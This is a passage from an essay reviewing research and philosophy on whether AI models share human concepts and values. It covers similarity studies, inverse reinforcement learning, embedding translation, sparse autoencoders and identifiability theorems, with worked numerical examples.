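(A model can exceed the ceiling because the majority's answer is easier to predict than one person's.)

The original models did best on questions about class boundaries and much worse on coarse and fine questions. One image classifier scored 36% on the coarse questions, barely above chance. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with the same colours, textures or backgrounds.

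This is compatible with the finding that language models reproduce human categories. Du and colleagues tested whether members of a category cluster together, which is closer to the class-boundary questions. A model can do well on that test and still represent poorly how the categories relate to one another, such as whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both text and images, also has this weakness. It did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but remained well below the models with extra training.

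For that training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model's representations to fit the human THINGS answers, including an estimate of how divided people would be on each triplet. This "teacher" then judged ten million new triplets of photographs, and other models learned to imitate its judgments. These models matched people's choices more often and became less certain on the questions that took people longer. On coarse questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. An AI that is uncertain about the same cases as people would be easier to supervise on edge cases, though these results come from questions about ordinary photographs.

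Models that had learned in different ways had quite different representations before the extra training and much more similar ones afterwards. They had converged on human judgments rather than on anything they had found in the world by themselves. The training also improved recognition from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. I don't think the tests can show that human categories follow real divisions in the world, as someone who believes in natural abstractions might conclude, because people also chose the categories that the models had to recognise.

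### Inferring values from someone with different concepts

None of these comparisons shows that a mismatch in concepts would lead an AI to the wrong values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested that link in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain the behaviour. Standard methods assume the person has an accurate picture of the situation.

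In one example, Alice wants a coffee and strongly prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can walk through the building, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the route, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

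Suppose Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she buys fast food. Suppose also that people choose their favourite among the places they think they can reach 95% of the time. If Alice knows every route, the probability of her three choices is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045, if she prefers fast food. An observer who started with even odds would then be 95% sure that she prefers fast food.

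A better observer also considers that Alice may not know about the unlocked buildings. If $\zeta$ is her behaviour, $R$ her rewards and $\tilde T$ her understanding of how the city works, this observer calculates

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

There are now four hypotheses, because Alice might or might not know the routes under either preference. If she prefers the bakery and doesn't know the routes, her choices have a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, far higher than under any other hypothesis. If the observer initially considers all four equally likely, it ends up about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

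Rane and colleagues simulated this situation with small grids in which some walls had passages that a person might overlook. In the hard case, the simulated person reached the preferred goal in only one of three grids. The standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the method that accounted for the person's understanding inferred the right one. When the simulated person knew about the passages, both methods worked about equally well.

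Of 100 people shown the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in the hard case and at least 98% did in the others. The instructions had warned them that someone might not notice the passages, so we can't tell how many would have considered that possibility without the warning.

A mathematical result sets an upper limit on how much worse the standard method can do:

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

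Here $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards, $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last term measures how far the person's expectations about the result of an action can be from the truth. That term equals 2 if the person mistakes an open passage for a solid wall. With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is then 180 times the largest reward, but the weighted total rewards from any two ways of acting can't differ by more than 20 times the largest reward. The formula is therefore informative only for small misunderstandings, and the simulation is better evidence about cases like Alice's.

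The observer has a more accurate picture of the city than Alice does. If capable AI systems converge on an accurate model of the world, they will often be in the same position, so convergence alone would not prevent the mistake. To avoid it, the observer has to model Alice's concepts but doesn't have to share them. This was easy in the simulation because the programmers had specified the one thing a person might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. In one of their examples, a person doesn't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and an AI could mistake this for a lack of interest.

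### Learning values from human-like similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether an AI learns people's values more easily when it judges the similarity of actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. One group of people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and another group rated how similar the actions were to one another.

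A simple learning program then tried to learn the ratings by trial and error. It received a fixed table of similarities from a language model. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received that action's rating, plus a little noise, as a reward. It could try only 25 of the actions during this phase. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 without further learning.

The program predicts the rating of a new action from those of similar actions it has tried. If $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the tried actions and $K_*$ their similarities to the new one, the prediction is

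$$\hat y=K_*^\top K^{-1}y$$

Suppose the program has tried stealing the quarter and refusing to pay the driver, and each received a rating of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. The two actions have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves. If a third action has a similarity of 0.6 to both, its predicted rating is 0.6 × (−2) / 1.5 = −0.8. If the program's table instead gives a similarity of only 0.1 to both, the prediction is −0.13, which is close to neutral even though the action is seriously wrong.

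Similarities from twenty language models had rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.40 with the human similarity ratings, with GPT-4 the highest. These correlations are low for concepts that matter to values, but they may understate the match. The GPT models rated how "related" two actions were, while people rated how "similar" they were. Rating pairs directly was also the method that did worst in the 2023 comparison of question types.

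The next table shows how strongly a model's match with human similarities correlated with the average reward that the program earned.

| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
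| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Models with more human-like similarities generally performed better, especially on new actions. These correlations come from only twenty models, so they could partly reflect other differences between good and bad language models. Those differences are less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because every model's performance improved when Wynn and colleagues gradually blended its similarities with the human ones.

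The evidence that human-like similarities make learning safer is less clear. During the learning phase, programs with more human-like similarities chose somewhat more actions rated below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just under 50, and that the same programs chose far fewer of the very bad ones. In separate simulations with artificial ratings, programs whose similarities were too far from the correct ones would have done better learning about each action separately.

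To check that human similarities don't help with every task, Wynn and colleagues changed the reward from morality ratings to the number of characters in each action's description. During learning, the average reward was then 80 with length-based similarities and 70 with human ones. When the reward was morality, it was 44 with length-based similarities and 80 with human ones. On new actions, though, the human similarities did slightly better even at predicting length, 48 against 44. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the 50 actions, but the control still worked as intended only during learning.

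Difficulty was the exception among the ten scales. Wynn and colleagues suspect that a shared representation doesn't help there because people differ too much in what they find difficult. That may be part of the reason, but human similarities worked reasonably well for difficulty. In the test on new actions, the program chose 144 actions rated below 50 when it used human similarities, compared with 574 when it used description length. Human similarities therefore seem to contain some information about difficulty that the more human-like language models did not capture.

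These results are hard to apply to current AI systems, which don't learn values from a fixed table of similarities. Wynn and colleagues also gave the task to nine chat models, which chose actions based on the descriptions and past rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral choice in the learning phase, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its reward fell to 0.1. The chat models had probably learned from their training how people would rate such actions, so the task was too easy to reveal much about the effect of their representations. A harder version would need actions where people accept the same principle but disagree about how to apply it.

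## Whether matching geometry means matching concepts

Studies that compare models with people usually treat a similar arrangement of objects as a sign of similar concepts, and the content premise depends on that inference. Philosophers were arguing about it in the 1990s, when the networks they discussed had only a few units.

### Concepts as positions in a space

In 1986 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents things by positions in a state space, which has one dimension for the activity of each unit. In a neural network, the relevant units are the hidden ones, between the input and the output. A concept corresponds to a point or region in this space, and concepts are similar if they are close together. Churchland's theory became known as state-space semantics.

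His simplified example was a space of faces with three dimensions, one of which might be nose width. Each face has a position in the space, and faces that look alike are close together. He thought a realistic space for human faces would need at least twenty dimensions.

Comparing two concepts in one person's space is easy. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how the theory could compare concepts between two people. If concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people's spaces are the same. Fodor and Lepore thought the dimensions of both spaces would at least have to have the same meanings. But whether two people mean the same thing was the original question, so the theory seemed circular.

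One of their later examples concerns two people with much the same beliefs about Nebraska. One thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara. The geometry doesn't determine how much this difference should count against their having similar concepts of Nebraska. The same difficulty arises more literally with networks, because two networks with different numbers of hidden units have spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

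### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can ignore the dimensions and compare the distances. On their view, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. Let $d^X_{ij}$ be the distance between network $X$'s representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. The similarity of two networks is the ordinary correlation between their distances, taken over all pairs of inputs:

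$$r(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\left(d^X_{ij},\,d^Y_{ij}\right)$$

This is nearly the same as RSA, except that it uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) gives an example from a longer version of the work, published in 2000. A network with one hidden unit represents three things at 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The three distances are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second, which gives a correlation of 0.91. The difference in the number of dimensions doesn't affect the calculation.

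To test the measure, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" encoding gave the intensity of light at twelve wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of those twelve intensities as eight binary digits.
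- The Gaussian encoding turned each intensity into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The sequential encoding left out the light altogether and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 1 to 627.

Five networks learned from each encoding, starting from different random weights. Each had three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. For the first three encodings, correlations between networks with different encodings were still above 0.8. They were somewhat lower when one network had the sequential encoding. A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, networks of different sizes with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that their measure was "a robust criterion of content similarity".

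The results across "species" are less impressive than they look, because three of the encodings were similar to begin with. The distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of almost 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding differed greatly from the others. In the second experiment, networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it.

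All the networks had also learned the same five colour labels. Their hidden representations resembled one another much more than they resembled the inputs, so most of the agreement came from the task. A network that sorts colours into five groups has to keep the groups apart, so any two such networks will agree to some extent, whatever else they have learned. The experiment shows that we can compare spaces with different dimensions, but it is weak evidence that matching geometry reveals shared concepts, because the experimenters supplied the concepts.

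The criterion is also strict. As You and colleagues found, vision and language models match much less closely in the exact distances between inputs than in which inputs are neighbours. If having the same content required the same distances, these models would share few concepts.

### Similar meanings with different extensions

In 1998, Churchland adopted the new measure as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that even a successful measure of similarity would not serve as a theory of meaning.

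Two expressions with the same meaning apply to the same cases, but expressions with only similar meanings usually don't. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but the patient is alive. Similar groups don't have to overlap at all. Male college seniors are much more like female college seniors than like rocks, yet nobody belongs to both groups of students. So you can't tell from a high similarity score how many cases two concepts have in common. This is a serious problem for writing an objective in shared concepts, because an objective ranks outcomes by the cases its concepts cover.

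Fodor and Lepore argued that similar concepts need not make even approximately the same statements true, because similarity is always similarity in some respect. Dogs are like cats in many ways, but "dogs are cats" isn't even roughly true. Which things count as close also depends on the respects we compare. If we replaced nose width with each person's weight in the space of faces, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

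Similarities don't combine well, because each one can hold in a different respect. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not like an explosion. Fodor and Lepore used this example to argue that we can't build the meaning of a sentence out of words whose meanings are merely similar to the intended ones. An objective usually takes a whole sentence to state, and each approximate word in it adds another chance of error.

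Their next argument was about preferences. Manufacturers design imitation diamonds to be as similar as possible to real ones, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. We normally explain actions by matching what people want with what they believe. If Marilyn wants a diamond and believes that she can get one only at a certain shop, we expect her to go there. If she believes that the shop sells things similar to diamonds, she may have no reason to go. (Alignment researchers have used diamonds to make a related point about an AI whose only goal is to produce them.)

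A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one, because stripes camouflage the tiger, but an animal's survival can depend on telling the two apart. Fodor and Lepore wrote that a fair part of cognition's purpose is to respond differently to similar situations. This seems to me the most useful part of their reply, because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. Even a representation that places almost every scene correctly may be useless to an animal if it misplaces the scene with the tiger.

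### Patterns of activity and meanings

Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of answering a different question. They had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how networks with different numbers of units could have similar patterns of activity. That result answers the question only if similar patterns have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore found no reason in Churchland's work to think they do.

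Suppose one person's space has only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person puts rocks in the same place on all three, but also has a dimension for how alive things are and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Comparing only the shared dimensions would show a perfect match, but the two people hardly seem to have the same concept of a rock. Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses all the dimensions, so it could detect the difference, but only if the test included things, such as turtles, whose distances from rocks would reveal it.

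Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defended a version of Churchland's programme. On his account, clusters of nearby points carry the content, and the individual dimensions don't need meanings. A cluster represents a property that its samples share and that helps explain why the network's output is correct for them. Two networks with different numbers of units can therefore have clusters with the same content. Shea accepts that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content, but he thinks state-space semantics can define identity too. Identity would be the limiting case, a correlation of exactly 1, even if no two real networks reach it.

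Shea treats a match on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as sufficient for shared content but not necessary. Two networks could refer to the same things while arranging them differently, much as two people can talk about the same thing with different conceptions of it. He also notes that Laakso and Cottrell apply the measure only to networks that have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. Under that restriction it is plausible that a match is sufficient, but largely because the restriction already guarantees that the networks agree about the training samples. That guarantee doesn't extend to edge cases, which are a problem because they are unlike the training samples.

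### Networks with different histories

People also learn about the same things from different experiences. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may both be able to tell dogs from other animals, but the breeder knows many more facts about dogs. Fodor and Lepore called this the problem of collateral information. If everything people know about dogs affects where "dog" lies in their representational space, two people could share the concept and still put it in quite different places.

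Calvo Garzon pointed out that the colour experiment had not tested this, because all the networks had learned from the same samples. He gave the example of a network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which makes 36 possible pairs. He argued that five well-spread pairs are enough for the network to learn the rule. A second network might learn from fourteen pairs, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. With enough examples, both could learn to add, but he expected their internal arrangements to correlate weakly because their training pairs were so different.

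He did not run the simulation, so this is a prediction. He developed the objection further in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003). According to his thesis, Laakso, Cottrell and Churchland all acknowledged that their published replies did not address the problem, and Cottrell said the simulations were never meant to.

Shea answers that the addition networks might share content despite their different arrangements, because shared content does not require matching geometry. This preserves the idea that people with different histories can have the same concepts. However, it also means that a low similarity score is no longer good evidence against shared concepts, so the measure can only provide evidence for them.

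### Four points in a square

In the colour experiment, Laakso and Cottrell knew which sample had produced each point. Removing this information shows how much it matters.

Suppose a network represents four kinds of tree at the corners of a square. Oak seedlings are at (0, 0), pine seedlings at (1, 0), mature oaks at (0, 1) and mature pines at (1, 1). The horizontal direction separates the species, and the vertical direction separates seedlings from mature trees. Reflecting the square from left to right moves each point $(x, y)$ to $(1-x, y)$, so the oaks and pines change places. The sides still have length 1 and the diagonals length $\sqrt2$, so all six distances between the labelled points are unchanged.

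There are 24 ways to attach the four labels to the corners, and eight of them preserve every distance. An observer given an unlabelled copy of the square and a list of the distances between the four kinds of tree could narrow the options to those eight, but would have only a one-in-eight chance of choosing the right one. The other seven would also give a correlation of 1. So even when two spaces have identical metric geometry, the geometry may not determine which point stands for an oak.

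Real data rarely form a perfect square, and an irregular shape with no symmetries has only one labelling that preserves all the distances. But a shape that is almost symmetric can still be matched wrongly. If we make the square 5% longer in one direction and match it to itself after a quarter turn, every label is wrong and differences of species become differences of age, yet the correlation between the two sets of distances is still 0.98.

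Churchland's best response is his 1998 claim that what a point represents depends both on its position relative to other points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The points on the left of the square represent oaks because oaks normally produce them. This settles what the points in the square represent, but it gives up the idea that we could identify a system's concepts from their arrangement alone.

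Calvo Garzon gave an example in which causes don't help either. It is adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or, in Calvo Garzon's version, "an undetached part that makes up 99% of a rabbit". A rabbit comes into view exactly when such a part does, so both translations fit everything the speakers do.

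Calvo Garzon then imagined one network that learns sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and another that learns sentences about white parts that each make up 99% of a rabbit or cat. Because "white" relates to the animals in the first network as it does to the parts in the second, he expected both networks to match the speakers' geometry equally well. Churchland suggested in correspondence that the second network would need extra words for parts and fractions, and that these might leave a visible trace in its space. Calvo Garzon replied that anyone who speaks full English already has those words.

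Quine's puzzle probably matters less for objectives than for philosophy, because an AI that protects every 99% part of a rabbit will also protect the rabbit. An AI that confuses oaks with pines, however, will plant the wrong forest. The most worrying cases are those in which two things have always affected a system in the same way but could affect it differently later. If every pine-shaped object a network has encountered was a living pine, we cannot tell from the causal history of its "pine" representation whether the concept also covers a phone mast disguised as a pine.

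### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

The square shows that unlabelled geometry can be ambiguous. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is ambiguous in practice for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that programs such as search engines can compare with the embeddings of other passages.

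The researchers had embeddings from two models, but no passage for which they had both models' embeddings. They trained a translator, vec2vec, to map embeddings from one model's space to the other's through a shared intermediate space. The training rewarded vec2vec for making translated embeddings hard to distinguish from genuine ones, as judged by a network trained to tell the two apart. It also rewarded vec2vec for returning an embedding to roughly where it started after translation into the other space and back, and for preserving the relations between passages.

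For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings of the same passages. (Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.) In the most successful tests, the researchers also used the translations to match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error. The method worked for models with different architectures, sizes and training data.

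This is a strong reply to the symmetry objection as it applies to these models. If the arrangement of passages were nearly symmetric, the translator could have met its training objective with the wrong matches, as the observer could with the square. The result also counts against Calvo Garzon's expectation that networks with different histories would have different geometries. It doesn't refute him, because different text datasets may still contain many of the same kinds of web page, and the models' histories are not as different as those of his two addition networks.

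The matching test is less demanding than it sounds. To match a passage correctly, its translation has to be closer to the right embedding than to the thousands of others in the collection. Most passages in an ordinary collection are about quite different things, so the translation has some room for error. If all embeddings have a length of 1, the distance between two with a cosine similarity of $c$ is

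$$\sqrt{2-2c}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.92 therefore puts a translation 0.4 from its target. Suppose two passages differ only in whether a pine is alive or made of steel, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The embeddings are then 0.2 apart, half the translation's error. The difference could still survive if the translator shifted both embeddings in the same way, but we can't infer this from the overall score. We would have to test it with pairs of passages that differ only in that respect.

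### Different features from the same network

To write an objective in an AI's concepts, developers would need to find the individual concepts as well as match whole passages. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the activity of a larger one as a combination of a few features from a long list. If $x$ is the larger network's activity, the autoencoder approximates it as

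$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and $a_i$ is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "conifers".

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that were trained on the same activations from the same language model and differed only in their random starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both.

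The two autoencoders described a single network, so the geometry was identical, but most of the features on one list had no close match on the other. One list might have a feature for conifers, for example, while the other had separate features for pines and for snowy forests, and both could still approximate the network's activity well. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as useful ways to break up the activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

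This is consistent with the success of vec2vec, which translates whole embeddings without dividing them into concepts. The network may still have definite concepts that the autoencoders fail to find consistently. Some types of autoencoder gave more consistent features than others. The shared 30% may also include many of the concepts people care about most. But a researcher who finds a feature called "honesty" in one run can't assume it is the model's own concept of honesty, because another run might have divided the same activity differently.

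### Carrying a concept to another model

Another way to find a concept is to compare two sets of examples. If $\bar x_+$ is a model's average activity on polite sentences and $\bar x_-$ its average activity on rude ones, the difference

$$v=\bar x_+-\bar x_-$$

is a direction that roughly corresponds to politeness. Adding it to the model's activity while the model is writing, a technique known as steering, can make the text more polite.

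If two models share the concept, we should be able to carry this direction from one to the other. Suppose a linear map with a constant, $y=Wx+b$, turns the first model's representations into the second's. The constant cancels when we subtract the two averages, so the translated direction is $Wv$. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned maps of this kind between language models of different sizes. They reported that directions from a small model could keep their steering effect when moved into a larger one.

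Steering is better evidence of shared content than a similarity score, because it changes what the second model does. A direction with the right distances to other directions might still have no effect, or a different one. But steering tests only for a general tendency in the output. A direction can make a model's sentences more polite even if the model would label a particular joke as rude and its users would not.

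A direction in a representation doesn't set the boundary between what a concept covers and what it doesn't, so two systems with matching geometry can still apply the concept to different things. Suppose two systems represent objects by two numbers, one for how much the object looks like a tree and one for how alive it is. In both systems, an oak is at (1, 1), a lorry at (0, 0) and a phone mast disguised as a pine at (1, 0). The first system counts something as a tree if the first number is above 0.5, and the second does if the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. They agree about the oak and the lorry, but only the first counts the mast as a tree.

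The two systems have exactly the same geometry, even for the edge case, and the direction from the lorry to the oak is the same in both, so every similarity measure would give them a perfect score. Their concepts have different extensions because the systems divide the same space in different places.

A good translation would still be useful here, because people could teach the first system the boundary and then translate it, along with the points, into the second system's space. Suppose the boundary is flat and translation never misplaces a point by more than a distance $\varepsilon$. Any case farther than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary will keep its classification, while a closer one may end up on the wrong side. Familiar oaks and lorries are likely to be far enough away, but the mast may not be.

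The translated line would show that the second system has enough information to sort most cases as people do, but not that the system uses that line when it decides what counts as a tree. To find out whether it does, we would have to ask the system about masts or watch what it plants.

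## When two world-models provably share a variable

A similarity score can be evidence that two systems share a concept, but not proof. A proof needs assumptions about the systems, for example that they make the same predictions. Several such theorems exist, and their value for alignment depends on whether their assumptions hold for the concepts an objective would use.

### Models with exactly the same predictions

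Language models, which predict the next word of a text, and image classifiers, which predict the label of a photograph, usually end with the same calculation. The network turns its input $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, the embedding $f(x)$. It also has a list of $M$ numbers for every possible word or label $y$, the unembedding $g(y)$. The probability of $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

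Suppose two models of this form, both with $M$ dimensions, give every label the same probability for every input. If we compare a label $y$ with a fixed reference label $y_0$, the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Now take $M$ labels whose difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ point in independent directions, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

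$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$$

A single invertible matrix $A$ converts the second model's embeddings into the first's for every input. This result belongs to identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's predictions determine its internal representations. It requires the embeddings and the difference vectors to span all $M$ dimensions, a condition called diversity. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model like GPT-2 can easily meet this condition, because it has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer dimensions.

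A linear map can stretch one direction and squeeze another, so the two models may have different distances and even different nearest neighbours. But it preserves flat boundaries exactly. If the first model's embeddings of living trees are those with $w\cdot f(x)>c$, then the second model's are those with $(A^\top w)\cdot f'(x)>c$. The two boundaries classify every case the same way, including unusual ones such as a steel phone mast disguised as a pine.

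This result comes close to proving the content premise for concepts with flat boundaries. However, it covers only the last layer of the network, and it assumes that the models agree about every possible input. That assumption already rules out most of what worries us, such as two systems giving different answers about a disguised mast.

### Models with nearly the same predictions

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions give nearly matching representations. The usual measure of how much two sets of predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

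$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the predictions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily close to zero while the embeddings are still far from linearly related.

A small version of their construction has two dimensions and four labels. In the first model, the unembeddings of oak, birch, pine and fir have length $\rho$ and point east, north, west and south respectively. A photograph of each tree has an embedding of length 1 in the direction of its label. The second model swaps the directions of birch and pine, and the embeddings of their photographs move with them. Both models rank the correct label first, but no linear map relates them. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and oak and pine are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

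The models differ only in how they divide the leftover probability. Given a photograph of an oak, the first assigns birch a higher probability than pine, and the second does the reverse. With $\rho=3$, both give oak a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence is 0.13. With $\rho=10$, both give oak 99.99%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0005, although the photographs' embeddings are unchanged. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew longer, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

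The arrangement behind these small leftover probabilities affects how the models can treat unclear cases. Suppose a photograph shows a sapling that could be an oak or a birch. In the first model, an embedding that points north-east gives those two labels equal probability and the others less. The second model has no such embedding, because oak and birch are opposite each other and any point that treats them equally gives pine or fir at least as much probability. This difference would never show up with clear photographs.

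Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in another they lay between cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close, and in two dimensions a class can't easily be near every class it resembles. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks made closer predictions and had more similar representations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence in large models, but it does mean that similar performance alone can't explain any convergence.

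### A stricter kind of closeness

KL divergence gives little weight to differences between tiny probabilities, so a guarantee needs a measure more sensitive to them. The first measure Nielsen and colleagues proposed uses the variances of log-probabilities. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ on this measure, their representations' dissimilarity score is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, so with 1,000 dimensions $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0005. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with two dimensions, weren't close enough for the bound to be informative.

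Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler measure. A logit is the score $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ that a label receives before the model converts scores into probabilities. Let $u(x)$ be the list of one model's logits for input $x$, shifted so that they add up to zero, and $u'(x)$ the other model's. The squared logit distance is

$$d^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

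and the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

$$1-\frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the least variable of the $M$ directions they occupy. In the example with four trees, $d^2$ equals $2\rho^2$. It rises from 18 to 200 as $\rho$ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence nearly vanishes.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some $\tau$:

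$$d^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With 50,000 possible tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that $d^2$ is below about 23,000, which is no use in practice.

The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher", usually by minimizing KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tried this on images labelled with visual attributes. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept the attributes linearly separable, as they were in the teacher, but students trained on KL divergence did not. So developers who have found a concept in one model can't assume that a distilled copy with nearly the same answers still has it in a form they can read.

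Matching logits might work for comparing two networks, but it doesn't help when comparing a network with a person. People can tell us which label they would choose and perhaps how sure they are. But the stricter measure requires the relative odds of thousands of labels they consider practically impossible, which they can't report.

### The same output from different machinery

The theorems about embeddings don't cover how a network arrives at its last layer. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines this in networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire input-output behaviour. Researchers can also view each hidden unit's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the image unit by unit.

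One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to develop further. Kumar and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, to train a second network to draw the same skull. The pictures matched, but the networks' hidden units looked very different.

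They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network came closer to what they call a unified factored representation. For example, one network might draw both halves of a symmetrical face with a single unit that responds equally to the left and right of the centre, while another learns each half separately. Their outputs may be identical, but only the first network has anything we could call a representation of the symmetry.

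When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the networks with unified representations were much better at changing one underlying feature of the picture while leaving the rest intact. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between observation and intervention, in which two representations can be equivalent for every observation and still differ under an intervention.

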